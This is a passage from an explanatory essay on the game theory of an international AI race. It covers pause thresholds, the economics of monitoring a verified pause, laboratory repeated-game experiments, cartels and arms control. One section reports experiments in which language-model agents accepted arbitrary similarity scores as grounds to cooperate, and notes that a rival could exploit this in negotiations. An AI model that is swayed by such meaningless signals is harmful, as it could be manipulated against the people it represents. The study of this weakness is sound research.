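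They then let the race run over many rounds, any of which may bring AGI and end the game. Suppose both paces earn the same income until AGI arrives, and each country answers a defection by accelerating permanently. Whether restraint holds then depends on how *c* compares with *g* times the chance that AGI arrives before the other side responds. In the first row of the table, restraint holds as long as that chance is below one half. Restraint is easier when AGI is distant, because a one-round head start is unlikely to decide the outcome and the defector still faces the dangerous race that follows.

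Repetition was less helpful in a later RAND paper about the United States and China, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026). Root begins with a single-round prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation would produce the most economic growth but both countries sabotage each other. He then adds "wonder weapons" made possible by AGI, repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and finds that each makes the rivalry less stable. Conditions for cooperation may appear only when he includes existential risks that accumulate over time.

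### When self-interest favours a moratorium

Roussel and colleagues ask how bad a catastrophe would have to be before a selfish state chose to pause. Their subject is superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant domains. A pause in their model removes the risk of catastrophe, while a racer that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of what it built. The choice depends on four variables:

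- the capability gap between the two states;
- the winner's advantage, W, from 0 (the loser does as well as the winner) to 1 (the winner takes everything);
- the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, measured in units of what a safe victory is worth;
- technological uncertainty, σ, about whether and how superintelligence can be built.

Take two equally capable states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. If both pause, each has an even chance of eventually winning safely. If one races while the other pauses, the racer's chance of winning rises to about 82%, but it must accept the 15% risk. Whether that is worthwhile depends on C, and the formulas give these thresholds at parity:

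| | Lowest C at which a state pauses if its rival pauses | Lowest C at which it pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.81 | 5.91 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.76 | 2.16 |

In the first row, both states race if they think a catastrophe would be less than 1.59 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. Roussel and colleagues call this region Preemption, and it includes the prisoner's dilemma. If the states think a catastrophe would be more than 8.86 times as bad, each pauses whatever the other does, and this region is called Safe Harmony. In the region between the two thresholds, called Trust, each state pauses only if it expects the other to.

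When one state is more capable than the other, the two have different thresholds for matching a pause. If the leader would win 73% of races run at equal speed, it will match a pause once C reaches 0.39, while the laggard will do so only once C reaches 2.79. If the gap is much larger, the leader may pause on its own while the laggard keeps racing in the hope of overtaking it, a situation the paper calls Subversion.

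The thresholds are low if the catastrophe is human extinction, which most people would rate as far more than nine times as bad as winning is good. But they depend heavily on the 15% risk figure, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. If a government puts the risk at 5%, the first threshold rises from 1.59 to 2.93. Their evidence that C is rising consists of expert statements, opinion polls, AI safety summits and new government institutes. These show growing concern, but not how a government would weigh catastrophe against victory. The paper is a preprint that had not passed peer review, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. Its model also treats the race as a single decision, so it can't show whether a pause would survive secret cheating.

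### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

People who oppose slowing AI development often argue that if their own side doesn't build the technology, a worse side will. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay by a philosophy teacher, interprets this argument as a claim that the race is a prisoner's dilemma and disputes that claim. It quotes a writer who thinks that the winner takes all and that "there is no pause button".

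*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) calls the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. It accepts, for the sake of argument, the usual reasons for racing: superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and states are rational and put survival first. But it argues that, under those assumptions, racing raises the risks of war between great powers, loss of control of the AI and damage to liberal democracy. For example, a state that expects permanent defeat has a strong reason to attack before its rival finishes. If racing is that dangerous, T, the payoff from racing while the rival holds back, is no longer the best outcome.

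The two sides disagree about the size of *c*, so neither can settle this by logic alone. The payoffs used by Abraham and colleagues put both positions on one scale. In their stag hunt, the confidence a country needs before it should hold back is *g*/*c*. If *g* is 2, this threshold is two thirds when *c* is 3 and one third when *c* is 6. When *c* is 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

The two governments may also be playing different games. Abraham and colleagues assume that both have the same estimate of the risks. If one puts *c* at 3 and the other at 1, the second will race whatever happens. If the first knows this, it will race too, even though it would have kept an agreement. Daley argues that a country that expects a lasting monopoly from its lead has no reason to join a monitoring scheme that warns its rival. Oye would call such a case Deadlock.

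In every game that Abraham and colleagues analysed, a country wants to accelerate if it believes its rival will. An agreement therefore needs a way to check compliance even if Katzke and Futerman are right.

### How long a verified pause could hold

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, takes the less favourable case, a prisoner's dilemma, and asks how much checking a pause would need and whether two countries would pay for it. Gan, an economist, derives the payoffs from assumed values. Each country values survival at 1 and sole control of advanced AI at another 4, and expects half of that control if both race or both pause. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one races and 40% if both do. Racing costs 0.8 and pausing 0.2. In the notation used here, this gives:

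- T = 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2
- R = 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5
- P = 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0
- S = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

If the victim of a secret advance learns of it in time, it restarts its own programme and both countries end up with P. The threat to restart is credible because the victim gets 1.0 by restarting and only 0.6 by waiting. If the victim learns too late, the cheat keeps T.

A country considering a breakout therefore compares a certain payoff of 2.5 (R) with a gamble that yields 3.2 (T) if the breakout is not detected in time and 1.0 (P) if it is. The gamble is no longer attractive once the chance of timely detection reaches (T − R)/(T − P), or 0.7/2.2, which is about 32%. The same fraction is the minimum discount factor needed to sustain cooperation in the basic repeated game.

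Gan assumes that evidence of cheating turns up at random, at an average rate of *m* findings a month. The chance of a finding within a response window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−mw). To bring this up to 32%, the countries need

m ≥ 0.383/w.

This is the deterrence bound. At the start of the pause, the window is 12 months, so *m* must be at least 0.0319, an average of one finding every 31 months.

Monitoring also has to be affordable. It costs each country 27*m*, and a country will refuse the agreement if that exceeds R − P, its gain of 1.5 over an open race. The participation bound is therefore

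m ≤ 1.5/27 = 0.0556.

The two bounds meet at a window of 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. With less time than this to respond, the countries would need more monitoring than they are willing to buy.

### Why the window shrinks

In Gan's main example, one country is six months behind the other. It would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped, because at first 81% of its progress comes from knowledge that spreads from the leader, and less spreads as the gap closes. During the pause neither country's AI improves, so the gap stays the same, but both keep installing chips, and the total doubles every six months. Quadrupling computing power only doubles the pace of research, but a secret programme launched late in the pause would still make the same progress in less time than one launched early.

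| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Findings per month needed to deter it | Payoff from the agreement after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.638 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.491 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.299 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.044 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.699 |

The window falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9, and from then on both countries get less from the agreement than the 1.0 they would get from racing. By month 24 they could still deter cheating, but neither would find it worthwhile. Neither country has cheated and the leader is still exactly as far ahead, so a government that watched only the capability gap would miss the problem.

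The last workable date depends heavily on the cost of monitoring. At half the cost, the critical window drops to 3.45 months and cooperation can last until month 31.8. After that, the planned restart at month 36 would come before a secret programme could catch up, so the calculation no longer applies. At double the cost, the critical window is 13.79 months, which is longer than the follower's window even on the first day, so the countries never reach an agreement. If the leader takes two months to restart its programme, the last workable date moves from month 18.9 to month 10.9. Chips that double every three months instead of six have the same effect.

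For comparison, Gan uses as a reference case Plan A, an AI Futures Project proposal in which the United States and China pause for five years from 2035. Gan suggests that both sides could extend cooperation by doing the same safety research under verification. This makes the pause safer and raises R, and in the example it moves the date to month 25.5.

### Rivals of nearly equal strength

Near-equal rivals have less time. A follower that is still six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader, and relies entirely on its own research, catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. No agreement is possible at the original cost, though one can at least begin if the cost is halved.

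If the countries are equally capable, any secret advance immediately puts the country that cheats ahead. How long they can sustain a pause then depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. They can't sustain one at all if a lead equal to six months of full-speed progress is enough, but they can sustain one until month 12.4 if it takes twelve months' worth.

### Deterred breakouts and successful ones

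A detection rate of 32% means that 68% of attempted breakouts would succeed. This rate still deters a government that makes the same calculation as Gan, because the loss from being caught (1.5) is large compared with what a successful cheat gains over complying (0.7). But a government that misjudges the odds, or wants victory more than he assumes, may try anyway and will probably succeed.

The countries could instead aim to stop nine breakouts in ten. At the start of the pause, this would take about 0.19 findings a month, six times the amount needed for deterrence, and each country would spend 5.2 to protect a gain of 1.5. Even if they spent the whole gain on monitoring, they would catch slightly under half of all attempts. This leaves little margin for error in T. If T were 4 instead of 3.2, the required detection rate would rise to 50%, just above that limit, and the agreement would fail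 from the first day.

### How far to trust the numbers

All these inputs are illustrative. Gan writes that the values placed on survival and control are not based on evidence, and that the dates are not estimates of how long a treaty would last. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. The finding that the window shrinks is more robust than any of the dates, because it requires only that computing power keep growing while capabilities stay the same. An agreement that also froze the supply of chips would stop the window from shrinking.

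Changing the assumed risk of a race can affect the result in unexpected ways. In the scenario behind the model, a full-speed race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, so the leader would rather wait than restart the race. Its threat to restart therefore isn't credible, and no amount of monitoring deters a breakout. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, so an agreement becomes possible at month 6.1, but it fails again at month 10.4. When Gan lowers the risk of a race to 28%, the threat is credible from the start, but the countries gain so little from pausing that they stop paying for monitoring almost at once.

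The follower may not gain much from a breakout either. In Gan's simulation, a follower that overtakes the paused leader still loses the race to the final milestone, AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower loses because it has less computing power and, once ahead, can no longer learn from the leader. A breakout is therefore worth 3.2 only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example as a weapon or a threat.

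Gan also counts only the money spent on monitoring, not the harm to security that Coe and Vaynman emphasise. If admitting inspectors exposed secrets worth 0.5 to each country, the most they would pay for monitoring would fall from 1.5 to 1.0, the critical window would lengthen to 10.3 months, and cooperation would end before month 6 instead of at month 18.9. If the loss exceeded about 0.64, they would not sign.

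Mutual racing remains an equilibrium even when both bounds hold, because a country that holds back gets at most 1.0 if its rival cheats, and it would get 1.0 by racing. Mutual defection is likewise an equilibrium in the repeated game.

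## Laboratory experiments on restraint

In the theory of repeated games, players who are patient enough can settle into either lasting restraint or permanent rivalry. Economists have used laboratory experiments to find out which one people reach. In a typical session, a dozen or more students sit at computers and play the prisoner's dilemma for money with an anonymous partner. After each round, a random draw determines whether the pair will play another, so players never know whether a round is the last. A 90% chance of another round has the same effect as a discount factor of 0.9. When a game ends, everyone gets a new partner and starts again.

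### Repetition and experience

In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) pooled the raw data from 15 papers, in which 2,415 subjects made 157,170 choices under 32 combinations of payoffs and continuation probability. At least one of them had co-written each of the papers that supplied 73% of the subjects, but the main results also hold in other researchers' data.

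The prospect of future rounds appears to increase cooperation much more once people have played several games. In one of the earliest experiments, in 1978, Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan raised the chance of another round from about 10% to about 90%, and first-round cooperation rose only from 19% to 36%. Their subjects played one game per treatment, against a programmed opponent. Later experimenters let people play many games in a row. From their data, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that the same change raises first-round cooperation by about 13 percentage points in a subject's first game and by 61 points in the fifteenth, from 20% to 81%.

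The theoretical threshold, (T − R)/(T − P), also becomes a better guide as subjects gain experience. The table gives the share of subjects who cooperated in the first round:

| | Discount factor below the threshold | Discount factor at or above it |
|---|---|---|
| First game | 34% | 51% |
| Seventh game | 14% | 49% |
| Fifteenth game | 17% | 53% |

Below the threshold, most people learn to defect. Above it, average cooperation changes little with practice, and about half of people still defect in the first round. By the seventh game, however, some treatments above the threshold had cooperation rates of more than 85%, while in others almost nobody cooperated.

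A known final round can also reduce cooperation. In experiments that Pedro Dal Bó published in 2005, people cooperated more when the game ended at random than when it lasted a fixed number of rounds, with the same expected length in both cases. Cooperation typically collapses as a fixed ending approaches. A later comparison, in which people contributed to a shared fund, found that average contributions did not differ between the two kinds of ending, but contributions fell more steeply by the last round when the ending was fixed.

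### The confidence needed to hold back

The threshold leaves out S, the payoff for holding back alone, because it is calculated for a partner who will cooperate until somebody defects. A subject newly paired with an anonymous partner can't be sure of that. Dal Bó and Fréchette therefore consider a player who thinks the partner will either always defect or follow permanent retaliation, and work out how likely retaliation must be for cooperating to be worthwhile.

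The calculation compares two amounts. If the partner always defects, a player who cooperates in the first round loses L = P − S. If the partner follows permanent retaliation, cooperating earns more over the whole game than defecting does, by

G = R/(1 − δ) − [T + δP/(1 − δ)].

The player should cooperate if the probability of a cooperative partner is at least L/(L + G). With the standard payoffs, L is 1. At δ = 0.6, G is also 1, so the required probability is 50%. It falls to 20% at δ = 0.75 and to about 6% at δ = 0.9.

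Now suppose that S, the payoff for holding back alone, is −15 instead of 0. The theoretical threshold is still 0.5, but at δ = 0.75 a player now needs to be 80% confident that the other will cooperate. Matthias Blonski, Peter Ockenfels and Giancarlo Spagnolo ran an equivalent game with 20 subjects, and hardly any were cooperating by the seventh game. In another experiment, where δ was 0.875 and players needed only about 5% confidence, 86% cooperated in the seventh game.

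The pooled data follow the same pattern. When the required confidence is above one half, people cooperate about as rarely as in a game played once, even if δ is above the threshold. When it is one half or less, first-round cooperation averages 56% in the seventh game and 63% in the fifteenth, and it is highest where very little confidence is needed. With enough patience, a repeated prisoner's dilemma works like a stag hunt, and reassurance can help. Public commitments such as the AI employees' appeal may therefore help once the parties can detect and answer defections.

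Subjects also carry expectations from one partner to the next. They were 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate with a new partner if the previous one had opened by cooperating, and another six points more likely if the previous game had lasted 15 rounds instead of five. Neither is much evidence about how the new partner will play, so two similar groups could settle into different habits because of early luck.

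In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021) had people play against robots, so that they knew their partner would retaliate permanently if they defected. Cooperation rose with the chance of another round, as the theory predicts. But some subjects cooperated for a while and then defected, perhaps because they expected the game to end soon. If so, overconfidence about when a game will end can break an agreement even when everyone knows the penalty.

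Most people use simple plans. In a 2015 experiment, Dal Bó and Fréchette asked subjects to specify in advance how they would respond to each possible move. When the temptation was large but δ was 0.9, 39% chose Tit for Tat, 17% permanent retaliation and 14% always to defect. Permanent retaliation did badly in Axelrod's tournaments, but people use it often enough that a player considering a single defection has to take it seriously.

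### Mistakes and unreliable signals

In most of these games, each player sees exactly what the other did. Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015), in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, tested what happens when they don't. They divided 206 subjects at New York University among three treatments with the same expected payoffs and a 90% chance of another round. In the first, players saw each other's moves. In the second, each move produced a signal that was wrong 10% of the time, and both players saw both signals. In the third, the signals were equally unreliable, but each player saw only the signal about the other's move, so neither knew what the other had seen.

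| | Cooperation in the first round | Cooperation in all rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Moves visible | 65% | 46% |
| Unreliable signals, seen by both | 73% | 58% |
| Unreliable signals, seen privately | 61% | 46% |

These figures come from the last four games of each session. Cooperation was no lower with private signals than when moves were visible, and over all rounds it was significantly higher when both players saw the unreliable signals. Theorists had expected private signals to make cooperation much harder, since a player who punishes a bad signal may look like an unprovoked aggressor.

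The subjects managed this by changing when they punished defection. When they could see each other's moves, the most common cooperative strategies were to punish the first defection. When signals were unreliable, the most common were to wait for more evidence before punishing. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, found the same tolerance among 384 subjects at Harvard. In their main treatments, the computer reversed one intended move in eight, and the partner saw the resulting move but not whether it was deliberate.

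A player who cooperated lost 2 points and gave the partner between 3 and 8, depending on the treatment. When the partner received only 3, permanent defection was the only equilibrium, and subjects cooperated 32% of the time. With larger benefits, cooperative equilibria existed, and subjects cooperated 49–61% of the time. In those treatments, subjects cooperated in 63–77% of the rounds immediately after a partner's first defection, compared with 13–42% in similar games without errors. Cooperative strategies also earned more than uncooperative ones.

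Subjects tolerated errors only up to a point. With the largest benefit, overall cooperation was 78% without errors and 82% when the computer reversed one move in 16, but only 59% when it reversed one in eight. Some subjects also said they had exploited others' patience by defecting first and cooperating later, or by cooperating once and hoping their later defections would look like accidents. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one repeat of the study, by Colin Camerer and colleagues in 2016, and counts it as successful.

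Other forms of uncertainty reduce cooperation more. Masaki Aoyagi and Fréchette had earlier given players a single noisy number that depended on both players' moves, similar to the market price in Green and Porter's model. The number could be a sign that somebody had defected, but it didn't identify who, and cooperation fell as the noise increased. Evans and Sesmero's *Noisy Payoffs in Prisoner's Dilemma* made the payoffs noisy, so subjects had to infer their partner's move from what they earned. Cooperation fell here too, apparently because subjects misread each other and couldn't direct their retaliation at real defections. So a signal that is sometimes wrong about a particular player may reduce cooperation less than one that leaves players unsure who was responsible.

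The encouraging results also come from games in which players lost little by waiting. In the experiment by Aoyagi and colleagues, the theoretical threshold for cooperation was a continuation probability of only about 0.26, far below the actual 0.9. Players also received signals after every round. If a cooperative partner has a 10% chance of producing a bad signal, two in a row will occur by accident only 1% of the time, while a partner who has begun to defect will produce two in a row 81% of the time. Waiting one more round therefore gives a player much better evidence. Between AI developers, an extra round might last several months, during which a defector extends its lead, so waiting could do the other developers much more harm.

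### Larger groups and changing partners

John Duffy and Jack Ochs compared fixed pairs with groups of six and 14 whose members changed partners after every round. The chance of another round was always 90%. In theory, a group can sustain cooperation if anyone who meets a defector then defects against everybody, because defection spreads and eventually hurts the first defector. According to Aoyagi and colleagues, the fixed pairs learned to cooperate but the larger groups could not sustain cooperation. Gabriele Camera and Marco Casari, among others, later found that cooperation with changing partners was fragile and possible only in very small groups.

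These experiments change more than the number of players. Someone in a group of 14 rarely meets the same person twice in a row and can't see what happens between other pairs, so retaliation mostly hits people who did nothing wrong. This is a severe version of the twelve-flatmate problem. Frontier developers are few and know each other by name, so in that respect they are more like the fixed pairs. The comparison would fail if a developer outside the agreement could advance unseen, or if nobody could tell which company had broken the agreement.

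### Contracts and mediators among AI agents

A player who can't retaliate effectively may still be able to rely on a third party. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several such arrangements using six large language models instead of people. The models played one another in four social dilemmas, including a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0. Without any arrangement to support cooperation, recent models defected consistently, whether or not they had an extended reasoning mode.

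The two most familiar of the four arrangements were repetition, in which agents kept the same partner, and reputation, in which they changed partners but could read a record of each new partner's earlier moves.

A mediator makes moves for any player that delegates to it, following a plan that everyone knows beforehand. For example, it might cooperate for both players if both delegate, but defect for a player that delegates alone. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a player whose partner has delegated gets 2 by delegating too and at most 1 by playing for itself. If only one player delegates, the mediator defects for that player, so a player that delegates is never the only one to hold back.

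A contract moves payoffs between players according to what they do. Suppose each player agrees to pay the other 2 for defecting. A player that defects against a cooperator then keeps 1 of its 3, while the cooperator ends up with 2. If both defect, the payments cancel out and each still has 1. Cooperating is now better whatever the other player does.

Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, gives the average results on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earned more became more common in the population:

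| Arrangement | Score with equal shares of each model | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Reputation, with the partner's own record | 0.321 | – |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records too | 0.227 | – |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

In theory, all of these arrangements can support cooperation among selfish players, so the differences come from how well the models used them. Reputation did worst, and more information made it worse still. In their written reasoning, models expressed doubt about other players' intentions far more often under reputation than under the others. Tewolde suggests that contracts and mediators work better because the agent can see how its incentives have changed, whereas it has to interpret a long record. Doubt about a partner similarly kept human subjects from cooperating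 in games where cooperation could have benefited them.

Selection made cooperation almost complete under repetition, mediation and contracts because the models that cooperated successfully also earned the most. Without any of these arrangements, selection removed GPT-4o, the only model that sometimes cooperated. Competitive pressure can therefore increase or reduce cooperation, depending on the rules of the interaction.

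The ranking applies to the particular versions of each arrangement that were tested. The agents selected a mediator or contract by proposing options and voting on them, but under reputation they had no way to agree on how to interpret a partner's past. Tewolde expects that other versions could produce a different order. With contracts, the software also detected every defection and collected every payment, an advantage that rivals outside the laboratory may lack. The experiment shows that AI agents will use a reliable enforcer, but two governments would first have to create one.

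AI agents can also trust poor evidence. In a related experiment, Tewolde and other researchers told models how similar they were to their partner, since an agent that expects its partner to reason as it does may find cooperation worthwhile. The models generally cooperated more when the reported similarity was higher, and it made little difference whether the score came from a meaningful test or was arbitrary. If companies or states used such agents to monitor or negotiate an agreement, a rival might be able to win the agents' cooperation with an arbitrary score.

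### Stakes, horizons and practice

The human subjects had little to lose. Fudenberg and colleagues paid them an average of $22 for a session of about 90 minutes, including $10 for turning up. Subjects took an average of 1.3 seconds to make a decision. A government deciding whether to trust a rival with its security would take longer and consult more people. Higher stakes might make it more careful to preserve an agreement, but they would also increase the temptation to cheat and the fear of being cheated, so the laboratory results don't show whether cooperation would rise or fall.

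Students in these games also play only for themselves and can answer a defection by pressing a key, so they do not face Oye's problem of control, the difficulty of organising a response.

These experiments have short time horizons. Games in the data pooled by Dal Bó and Fréchette lasted about three rounds on average, with only moments between rounds. Ending a game at random reproduces the risk that a relationship will stop, but players don't have to give up something now for a benefit several years later.

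Defectors in these games also gained only a few points, and their partners could retaliate as long as the game continued. The experiments therefore test whether the prospect of retaliation deters people, but not whether it still does when a successful defection would remove the other side's ability to retaliate. Mutual defection also did not risk a disaster for both players, while the risk of such a disaster is the main reason many people want AI developers to slow down.

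Practice may be the most important difference. Repetition had its large effects only after people had played several complete games and seen how they ended. AI developers and governments would be playing their first game of this kind, though their past dealings with each other on other matters may shape what they expect.

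## Studies of many agreements: cartels and arms control

The managers of a price-fixing cartel have much more at stake than laboratory subjects do, and they may deal with the same rivals for decades. No court will enforce an illegal cartel's agreement, so the members have to enforce it themselves. Good records of many cartels survive, because prosecutors obtained their papers or because the cartels operated openly in countries that allowed them.

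### How long cartels last

The economists Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, compared nine samples of cartels. They left out cartels run by governments, such as OPEC, which pursue political aims as well as profit. The average cartel lasted between 3.7 and 10 years, depending on the sample. For a later paper, Levenstein and Suslow (2010), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, they collected 81 international cartels convicted in the United States or Europe since 1990. The table gives some of these averages:

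| Sample | Cartels | Average life in years |
|---|---|---|
| International cartels, 1888–1984 | 54 | 7.3 |
| American prosecutions, 1955–1997 | 1,348 | 5.4 |
| Japanese export cartels, 1967–1972 | 40 | 10 |
| International cartels convicted since 1990 | 81 | 8.1 |

How long cartels last varies widely around these averages. Many collapse within a year, but between 12% and 37% last ten years or more in the samples where this figure is available. The De Beers diamond cartel lasted a century before it first broke down.

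The average duration of cartels depends on how researchers count. The 71 international cartels studied from between the world wars lasted 8.3 years on average, or 3.7 years leaving out those that the Second World War cut short. Cartels also tend to break up and form again, and it isn't always clear whether a price war ended a cartel or punished a member for cheating. Members of a cartel in organic peroxides later disagreed about whether it had ended around 1992 or had only gone through a difficult period.

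Samples built from prosecutions also leave out some cartels. Levenstein and Suslow think their own estimate of average duration may be too high, because a cartel that fails quickly may never attract the authorities' attention. Cartels that hid successfully are missing too, and nobody knows how long those last.

### What ended them

Since a 1964 article by George Stigler, many economists have expected secret cheating to destroy cartels. In four samples of international cartels that Levenstein and Suslow reviewed, "cheating and disagreement" ended between 24% and 59% of the cartels. But this category combines cheating with open quarrels over market shares, which are a different problem. Detailed histories of 50 cartels in 19 industries make it possible to separate the two. New producers entering the market ended just over a third of these cartels, failed bargaining ended about a quarter, and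 cheating ended three of the 50.

Firms still can't ignore cheating. Successful cartels had usually invested heavily in detecting it, and where firms couldn't prevent it, a cartel might never have formed. The records therefore understate the problem, and Fearon made a similar argument about the records of negotiations.

Of the 81 cartels in the sample, almost 80% ended when antitrust authorities intervened, and only six ended mainly because of cheating. But a member's self-interest could lead to an intervention, because the authorities offered lighter penalties or full amnesty to firms that confessed. The chemical company Rhône-Poulenc, already in trouble over a vitamins cartel, gave evidence about a second cartel in methionine, a feed additive. Monsanto had refused to join the methionine cartel, which no longer had much effect on prices. Rhône-Poulenc said nothing about a third cartel, in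 methylglucamine, whose two members controlled the entire world market. Levenstein and Suslow conclude that the authorities can become "the instrument of the defecting firm".

New competitors can destroy an agreement even if every member complies. In 1991, Chinese producers had 3% of the world market for vitamin B6. By 1993 they had 48%, and the cartel gave up the following year.

### Members, monitoring and compensation

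Levenstein and Suslow found that the number of members had no significant effect on the risk of breaking up among the cartels they studied, which had between two and 35 members. In an older American sample, 64% of cartels with more than ten members lasted at least six years, compared with 52% of smaller ones. In the simplest repeated-game model, by contrast, ten firms need far more patience than two to maintain an agreed price.

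One explanation is that large cartels often rely on a trade association, which gives members a way to communicate and settle disputes. In the sample of 81, cartels that actively used an association were less likely to collapse on their own but more likely to be caught, since associations leave written records. Another possibility is that two or three firms can often keep prices high without an explicit agreement, so the cases where collusion is easiest never enter the data.

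A cartel's share of the market seems to matter more to how long it lasts than the number of firms in it. Three of the studies that Levenstein and Suslow reviewed found that cartels last longer when their members control more of the market. An agreement among frontier AI developers would also be harder to sustain if a capable company stayed out.

Four in five of the 81 cartels exchanged figures on sales, production or prices. Some had auditors certify the figures, and several European cartels sent their data to Fides, a Swiss company that returned only industry totals. Monitoring had no significant effect on whether a cartel collapsed. But this is weak evidence that monitoring doesn't help, because so few cartels went without it, and those few may have been in markets where firms could already see what their rivals were doing.

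A third of the cartels had agreed beforehand what to do when a member sold more than its quota. In the vitamin A cartel, a company that was ahead of its quota had to slow its sales, and if it was still well ahead at the end of the year, it had to buy vitamins from the others. A company so gained little by overselling, and nobody had to establish whether it had cheated or had a good year. Cartels with such schemes were significantly less likely to collapse.

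Cartels that carried out punishments were significantly more likely to collapse. This can fit the repeated-game models, because a threat that works doesn't have to be carried out. Levenstein and Suslow regard the threat of retaliation as essentially universal in their sample, but only 19% of the cartels are known to have retaliated. Those that did were often arguing about the terms of the agreement. In the American sugar industry, cartel members mostly ignored violations or matched them, without starting an all-out price war. The laboratory subjects who faced unreliable signals were similarly patient.

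Cartels also improved with practice, as the laboratory subjects did. Swedish brewers negotiated for a decade, largely without success, before forming a cartel in 1894 with better means of control. Their next cartel, formed in 1906, lasted 50 years.

### Which weapons agreements held

For arms control, Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, list 44 attempts to restrict weapons, from ancient Indian laws against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. Their verdicts, as of October 2022, divide as follows:

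| Outcome | Attempts |
|---|---|
| At least partly successful | 29 |
| Failed | 6 |
| Short-lived | 3 |
| Collapsed after the Cold War | 3 |
| Unknown | 3 |

These counts are rough because one entry covers five agreements on American and Soviet or Russian nuclear arsenals, while the Outer Space Treaty has two. The verdicts also depend on judgement. For example, the list classifies the ban on cluster munitions as generally successful, although Russia and Syria, which never joined, have used the weapons.

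Scharre and Lamberth think the success of arms control depends first on a weapon's military value compared with how horrible it seems. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than gas, but states have kept them because they are also far more useful. The legal scholars Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, who studied the history separately, also consider effectiveness arguably the most important influence on whether states accept limits.

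Clear rules also help. Bans on gas and blinding lasers held up better than rules that allowed submarines or bombers to attack some targets but not others. States at war soon attacked the forbidden targets too, partly because the limits were hard to follow in combat. Complicated rules did better in peacetime treaties between the superpowers. Scharre and Lamberth doubt that a rule of "no AI" could work as "no gas" did, because people disagree about what counts as AI. They think states are more likely to agree on limits for particular military uses.

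### Agreements that ask for little

A high success rate may show only that states sign agreements to do what they would have done anyway, as the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom pointed out in 1996. If so, it is weak evidence that they would keep an agreement to give up something they badly wanted. Oye's advice to suspect Harmony when one sees cooperation applies to a whole list of treaties.

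Several successes on the list fit this description. States have kept weapons off the moon and out of Antarctica, where weapons had little military value. Members of export-control groups such as the Missile Technology Control Regime agree not to spread technologies that many of them own. Scharre and Lamberth call these groups "security cartels" and say non-compliance is generally not a major concern, because members already want to keep the technology from others.

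The more demanding agreements have a worse record. Five entries capped or eliminated major weapons that great powers already had or could build: the naval treaties, the limits on nuclear arsenals, and the treaties on missile defences, intermediate-range missiles and conventional forces in Europe. By 2022 only the limits on nuclear arsenals still counted as a success. The naval treaties were short-lived, and the other three collapsed after the Cold War. These five are a better guide than the other 39 to how an agreement to slow a technology that both sides consider decisive would fare.

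Defenders of treaties can reply that states sometimes held back from using weapons that would have helped them. Gas is useful in war even when it kills nobody, because it forces enemy troops to fight in masks. Scharre and Lamberth point out that Germany used gas extensively in the Second World War, but never against powers that could retaliate in kind. Germany therefore had a use for gas when it held back against those powers, but fear of retaliation explains its restraint better than the treaty does.

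The 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines is stronger evidence that treaties themselves make a difference. Since its signing, states have removed from their arsenals or destroyed more than 53 million mines, and the United States, which did not join, pledged in 2014 to stop using them outside the Korean Peninsula. But Russia and China also stayed out, and many members may have given up mines they weren't using.

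A treaty can also matter when every signatory wants what it requires. In a stag hunt, an agreement that draws a clear line can give each side the confidence it needs to hold back. Scharre and Lamberth value formal agreements chiefly for this kind of coordination. To judge a treaty's effect, we need to know what the parties would have done without it, and we can't learn that from a list of signed treaties. We also can't learn from it how often states held back without a treaty. The three unspoken understandings on the list all count as successes, but an unspoken understanding is unlikely to be listed unless it worked for a while.

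The cartel findings have the same weakness. Firms that trust each other may be more willing to adopt a compensation scheme and also more likely to stay together, as Levenstein and Suslow acknowledge. Their coding adds another bias because they recorded whether a cartel had ever used a scheme, and a cartel that lasts 15 years has more chances to adopt one than a cartel that lasts two. Compensation schemes could therefore appear to prolong cartels even if they had no effect on how long they lasted.

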